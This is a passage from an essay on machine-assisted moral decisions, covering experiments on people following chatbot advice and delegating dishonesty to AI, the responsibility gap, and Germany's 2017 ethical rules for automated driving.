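In a later study by the same researchers, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), some of the advice came without arguments. People followed it as readily as advice that gave reasons, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way to escape a dilemma. If they are right, a machine that explains its reasons won't necessarily give people the understanding that Hills wants.

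Bad advice may also influence people more than good advice. In an experiment by Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues, people could earn more money by lying about a die roll. Advice encouraging dishonesty made them lie more, but advice encouraging honesty didn't make them more honest. Advice from an AI system had similar effects to advice from people, whether or not participants were told the source.

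These experiments used hypothetical trolley problems or small sums of money, and language models that are now old. Doctors with real patients might think harder about the advice, though perhaps not when they are tired. But the results cast doubt on the idea that people will treat a machine's view as just one piece of evidence, because most of the trolley participants didn't think the advice had influenced them.

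### Who answers for the decision?

If the hospital follows the computer and wrongs the older patient, he can't sue the computer. Moor argues that a computer can cause a bad result without being morally or legally responsible for it. He says the people who use it must keep asking how anyone has shown it is competent, and why it is better than a person for this decision. He worries that economic pressure will stop them from asking. He also warns that people can hide behind a computer. For example, a company might announce that its computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which fifth of the employees have the least seniority.

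Sparrow holds the designers or users responsible for whatever a machine does, even in situations they couldn't anticipate. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use the machine if the stakes are high enough. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave a gap in responsibility, because nobody controls their behaviour well enough to be fairly blamed for it. But people can be to blame for taking a risk even if they don't foresee exactly what will happen. For example, a hospital that relies on an untested program to rank patients does something wrong even before the program ranks anyone.

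Requiring a doctor to approve every ranking doesn't solve the problem. If she has 30 seconds for each and too little information to disagree, she will take the blame for decisions she didn't really make. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Delegation can also make it easier for people to do wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues had people report die rolls for money. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated this to a machine and could set its goal anywhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. They didn't have to tell the machine to lie, because they could ask for more profit. A hospital administrator could similarly ask a computer to balance fairness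 and revenue without saying which patients should lose out.

In 2017, a German government commission published 20 ethical rules for automated and connected driving. The rules put human life ahead of animals and property. They state that a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program it in a way that is beyond ethical question, and that a technical system can't replace the judgement of a responsible driver. If an accident is unavoidable, the car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also rejected offsetting victims against one another, though it said general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Under the rules, responsibility moves from the driver to the manufacturers and operators, and to the public bodies that make the relevant decisions. Germany's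 2021 law on autonomous driving includes a similar ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

The commission couldn't keep these choices out of the machine entirely, since a manufacturer that declines to program them still affects who gets hurt. But on age and sex, the commission did what Moor recommends, which is to have people set the priorities and machines apply them.

Other people have set different priorities for other machines. The American kidney score takes account of a patient's age, which the German rules would forbid a car to do. Both rules may be defensible. A transplant is meant to prolong life, so the number of years it would add is at least relevant to who should get it, but a pedestrian's claim not to be run over doesn't depend on how long they will live.
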